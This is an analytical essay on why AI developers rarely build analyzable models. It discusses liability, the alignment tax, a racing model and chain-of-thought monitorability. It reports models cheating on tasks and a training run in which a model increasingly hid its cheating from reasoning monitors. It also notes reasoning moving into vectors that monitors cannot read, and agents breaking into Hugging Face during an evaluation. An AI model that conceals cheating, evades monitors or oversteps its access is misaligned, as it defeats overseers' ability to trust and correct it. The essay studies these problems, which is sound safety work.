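Frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, do badly on the first condition because a general assistant has no short, stable specification. Developers can write narrower rules for agents that carry out tasks on a computer. For example, a company can write an exact rule against an agent sending files outside its network, but not one requiring the agent's advice to be sound.

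Everyday failures cost AI developers money because customers who get bad code can switch to a rival, but developers could not cover the damage from a very large failure. For example, if a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion had a model with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $200 billion. The company's own expected loss would be at most $10 billion, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. Spending $50 billion on a safer design that removed the risk would therefore be worthwhile for the public but not for the shareholders.

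Lawsuits can make developers bear more of the smaller losses. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that California had sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A win for the state would give developers a stronger reason to prevent such incidents, but they could respond with better isolation and monitoring, which don't require an analyzable model.

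The case for analysis is also weaker when faults are easy to correct. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct most faults easily, because it can retrain or withdraw the model at any time. Once it has published the weights, it can't withdraw or correct the copies other people have. And as with Tesla's driving network, correcting a fault means more training and then more tests, which may not reveal what else is wrong.

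Outside demand for evidence grew quickly in 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The commitments are voluntary, and the minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after the auditors must be hired. The companies will also hire their own auditors, an arrangement Anderson criticised when it was used in the Common Criteria.

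The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers of opaque models can meet most such demands with test results, incident records and descriptions of their safeguards. Aviation rules helped CompCert because they made the faster, opaque compiler impractical to approve. But no frontier developer has an analyzable alternative, so for now stricter rules will mostly produce more testing.

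*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns that companies can carry out audits as rituals that don't reduce risk. It also describes how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. After fatal accidents, the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year. AI developers could make the same mistake by relying on a model's good record in one setting when they release it in another.

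A small core that engineers can analyze separately is more promising. Nobody knows how to divide a frontier model's weights into a critical part and the rest, but the software around the model is easier to divide. The code that controls which files an agent may open and which websites it may contact could be short enough to prove correct, as seL4 was. That guarantee would hold whatever the model did, but it would not prevent harm from something the agent is allowed to do, such as giving medical advice. Kroll and colleagues add that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because safety depends on how the components, the people and their incentives interact.

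The last condition, a small performance gap, fitted the older cases best, and frontier AI is a long way from meeting it.

### The alignment tax

A larger alignment tax discourages developers more. If an ordinary model costs $100 million to train and an aligned one of equal ability costs $110 million, most developers could afford the difference. If the aligned model needs 100 times as much computation, it costs about $10 billion. The small weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained needed at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability.

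Checking a new model can also delay its release. If the check takes six months and rivals release a model every two months, the checked model will be about three releases behind when it goes on sale.

Some alignment methods have improved performance instead of reducing it. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, an early 2025 essay by people at AE Studio, which does alignment research, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers reward a model for answers people prefer. Researchers developed it to make models less harmful, and it became standard because it also made them more useful. The essay compares alignment with solar power, whose price fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 after decades of investment.

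The essay lists ten methods that improved both behaviour and performance. Some train a model to criticise, correct or grade answers, and others change how a model is trained or how it searches for an answer. None lets anyone derive a large model's behaviour from its weights. The methods show that developers can improve behaviour with little loss of performance, but they provide little evidence about how much performance analyzable designs would lose.

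### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects AI developers' willingness to take safety precautions. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

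A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two such teams have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and neither knows how capable it is. Each team places no value on its rival's success, so its expected value is its chance of winning multiplied by its own safety level.

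| Rival's safety | Own safety | Chance of winning | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 0.500 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 59.5% | 0.536 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 59.5% | 0.238 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40.5% | 0.243 |

When both teams take every precaution, either can gain by cutting its safety to 0.9. The other then has a reason to cut too, and this continues until both reach 0.5, where neither gains by changing its level. Competition halves each team's expected value and raises the risk of disaster from zero to 50%.

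For n teams with capabilities between 0 and μ, the safety level at which nobody gains by moving is

s = μ / (e × n)

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. The formula balances two effects. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects are equal when s × e / μ = 1/n.

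When the enmity between teams (e) and the importance of skill relative to cutting corners (μ) are both 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80%. Halving e or doubling μ lowers the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

In this model, if the teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50% to 67% for two teams and from 80% to 83% for five. AI developers publish benchmark scores, so they know a good deal about one another.

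These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner, in which every precaution slows a team down. Real developers release one system after another and can lose customers between releases. The model does show that a developer may cut precautions even though a disaster would hurt it as much as anyone, and even though all the teams would do better if none of them did.

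### Does good behaviour sell?

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition has helped so far, because the pressure to release new models has also pushed companies to build better alignment tools. The main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour. A separate model then scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on". Scores for bad behaviour fell sharply during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether".

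The trend seems to have continued. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

So competition probably gives customers better-behaved models. But Petri scores a model on its behavior in tests, and a company can raise that score without anyone learning why the model behaves as it does. Customers also cannot easily tell such a model from one whose workings are understood. If a model fails badly once in 100,000 requests, a customer who tries 1,000 has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. A readable model without this fault would look the same in 99% of such trials, and the customer would have no reason to pay more for it.

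Automated audits run many more tests than a customer can and find more faults, but they also give developers a target to aim for. A commenter on the clean-energy essay objected that it assumes someone has solved deception and *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim at it. Another pointed out that companies could claim alignment subsidies for work that only makes their models more capable.

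Demand for well-behaved models therefore doesn't create much demand for analyzable ones. The main exceptions are buyers who need reasons as well as results, such as lenders who must explain why they refused someone credit. Some insight into their own models is also useful to developers, because it helps them find faults. For a few years they got some of that insight without extra work, from the reasoning their models wrote down.

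### Why models reason in words

A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps, called its *chain of thought*, before it answers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why hard problems require these steps. To choose each word or word fragment, a transformer passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the top layer can return to the bottom only as text that the model writes and then reads.

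If a problem has 500 steps, each of which depends on the one before, a network with 100 layers that can do one step per layer can complete only 100 steps before it must write down its progress. It needs four such notes before it can finish, and it uses this text the way a person uses paper to do long division.

Models mostly write the notes in ordinary language, though they could in principle use a private code, because they first learned from enormous amounts of human writing. Developers then reward them for correct final answers, usually without grading the steps. As a result, models have often stated in their reasoning that they were about to cheat, and a second AI system that reads the reasoning can flag this. Reading the reasoning has also helped developers notice faulty tests.

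Written reasoning does not make a model analyzable, because it leaves out part of what the network computes and nobody can derive the model's behaviour from it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning from tasks where it only tends to do so. A monitor can count on having relevant text to read only for the first kind, and even then the text may omit what matters. They warn that clean-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety.

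Still, unlike other attempts at transparency, having models write out their reasoning made them more capable, so developers did not have to give up performance to get it.

### Reasoning in vectors

A language model discards a lot of information when it writes a word. Choosing one entry from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys about 17 bits, while the model's internal state at that moment might be a *vector*, or list, of 4,000 16-bit numbers, which is 64,000 bits in all. Much of that may be useless, but a model that feeds the vector back into itself can keep several unfinished ideas open and doesn't have to take time to produce grammatical sentences.

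A model can also run the same layers several times before writing anything. The 100-layer network in the example could complete all 500 steps in five passes and write only the answer. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a looped design of this kind.

If such designs perform better, a developer that keeps its system's reasoning in readable text will then be at a disadvantage, like a team in the race model that takes an extra precaution.

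### What researchers asked of developers

Korbak and colleagues included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, as well as academics and government researchers. They asked developers to do three things:

- create standard measures of how well a monitor can understand a model's reasoning
- publish the results, with their limitations, in the documents that accompany each new model
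- take the results into account when deciding whether to train or release a model

The third request could be expensive. They suggested that a company might return to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became less readable during training, or reconsider a design that doesn't reason in words. They did not ask companies to promise to keep reasoning readable in every case, because training that shapes the reasoning directly might sometimes make a model much safer. They also made no recommendation on showing the reasoning to users, since embarrassing passages could pressure companies to train models to write reasoning that merely looks good.

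Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the results of one training run as an example of why. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small, was not part of any product, and put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its results. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

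If 1,000 solutions had involved cheating at the start, the model would have failed to mention it in its reasoning for 112 of them. By the end, with 26% more cheating, that number would have risen to about 459. Someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a similar run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often, which suggests the pressure caused the change. One pair of small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

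### Readability in 2026

Google's policy removes one cause of decline, but readability also depends on how capable the model is. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over what their reasoning looked like when told to change it, and described this as reassuring. By November, OpenAI researchers were less hopeful. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models that were better at predicting text before any further training could also do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some design changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call their measures of both abilities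 imperfect, but conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The institute's agreement matters because it is a British government body that tests models before release but doesn't sell them.

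This trend is hard for a developer to resist because better text prediction is one of the main reasons to train a larger model. A developer could keep its models readable by limiting that improvement, but its rivals would not have to do the same.

Some results are more encouraging. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models specifically for readable reasoning made them easier to monitor, including models whose reasoning had become harder to follow. Nobody yet knows how well the gains last through further training. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared models that reason in words with models that reason in vectors, testing whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on a hint in the question, such as a leaked answer. The type of task and the monitor's access to the network's internals mattered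 more than whether the model reasoned in words. That is good news for developers, who have full access, but customers and outside auditors may see only the text.

Developers have met the first two requests better than the third. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an inexpensive way to have a language model grade whether reasoning is legible and complete, and OpenAI has published its own measurements. Some measurements came late. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any current model, but that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not exist yet.

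In September 2026, safety researchers said that Astra reasoned less in visible text than its predecessors. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that people arguing about this, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 request. A chief scientist's support for readable reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that the company's next model will have more of it. draganover writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond monitoring written reasoning, and wants every frontier developer to publish how its models' abilities without written reasoning grow.

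### How AI differs from the older cases

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas thousands wrote ordinary software. A small group can agree on limits more easily, and in the race model both fewer teams and less enmity generally reduce the danger. If every developer kept its models' reasoning readable, none would lose ground to the others. Pachocki calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026). But a company that stayed outside the agreement, or secretly broke it, could gain by using a more efficient design. Outsiders would need a way to verify compliance, and a developer may not want to reveal how its model works.

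Unlike compilers and aircraft, AI can also help analyze itself. Models already audit other models and read their reasoning, and they write proofs about software. If models learned to explain networks as well as they prove theorems about programs, the alignment tax could fall quickly. But there is no equivalent of a proof checker to reject bad explanations of a network. A model that audits its successor may also miss faults they share.

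The third difference is who suffers from a failure. Intel adopted proof widely after the Pentium's division error, and airlines had to carry collision-avoidance systems after two midair collisions. Kroll and colleagues quote the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood". Rinehart also relies on learning from failure, citing political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's view that societies become safer by trying things, absorbing the failures and correcting them. This works as long as each failure is small enough to recover from. If a failure of advanced AI harmed everyone at once, developers might not get the chance to return to a design they could analyze.
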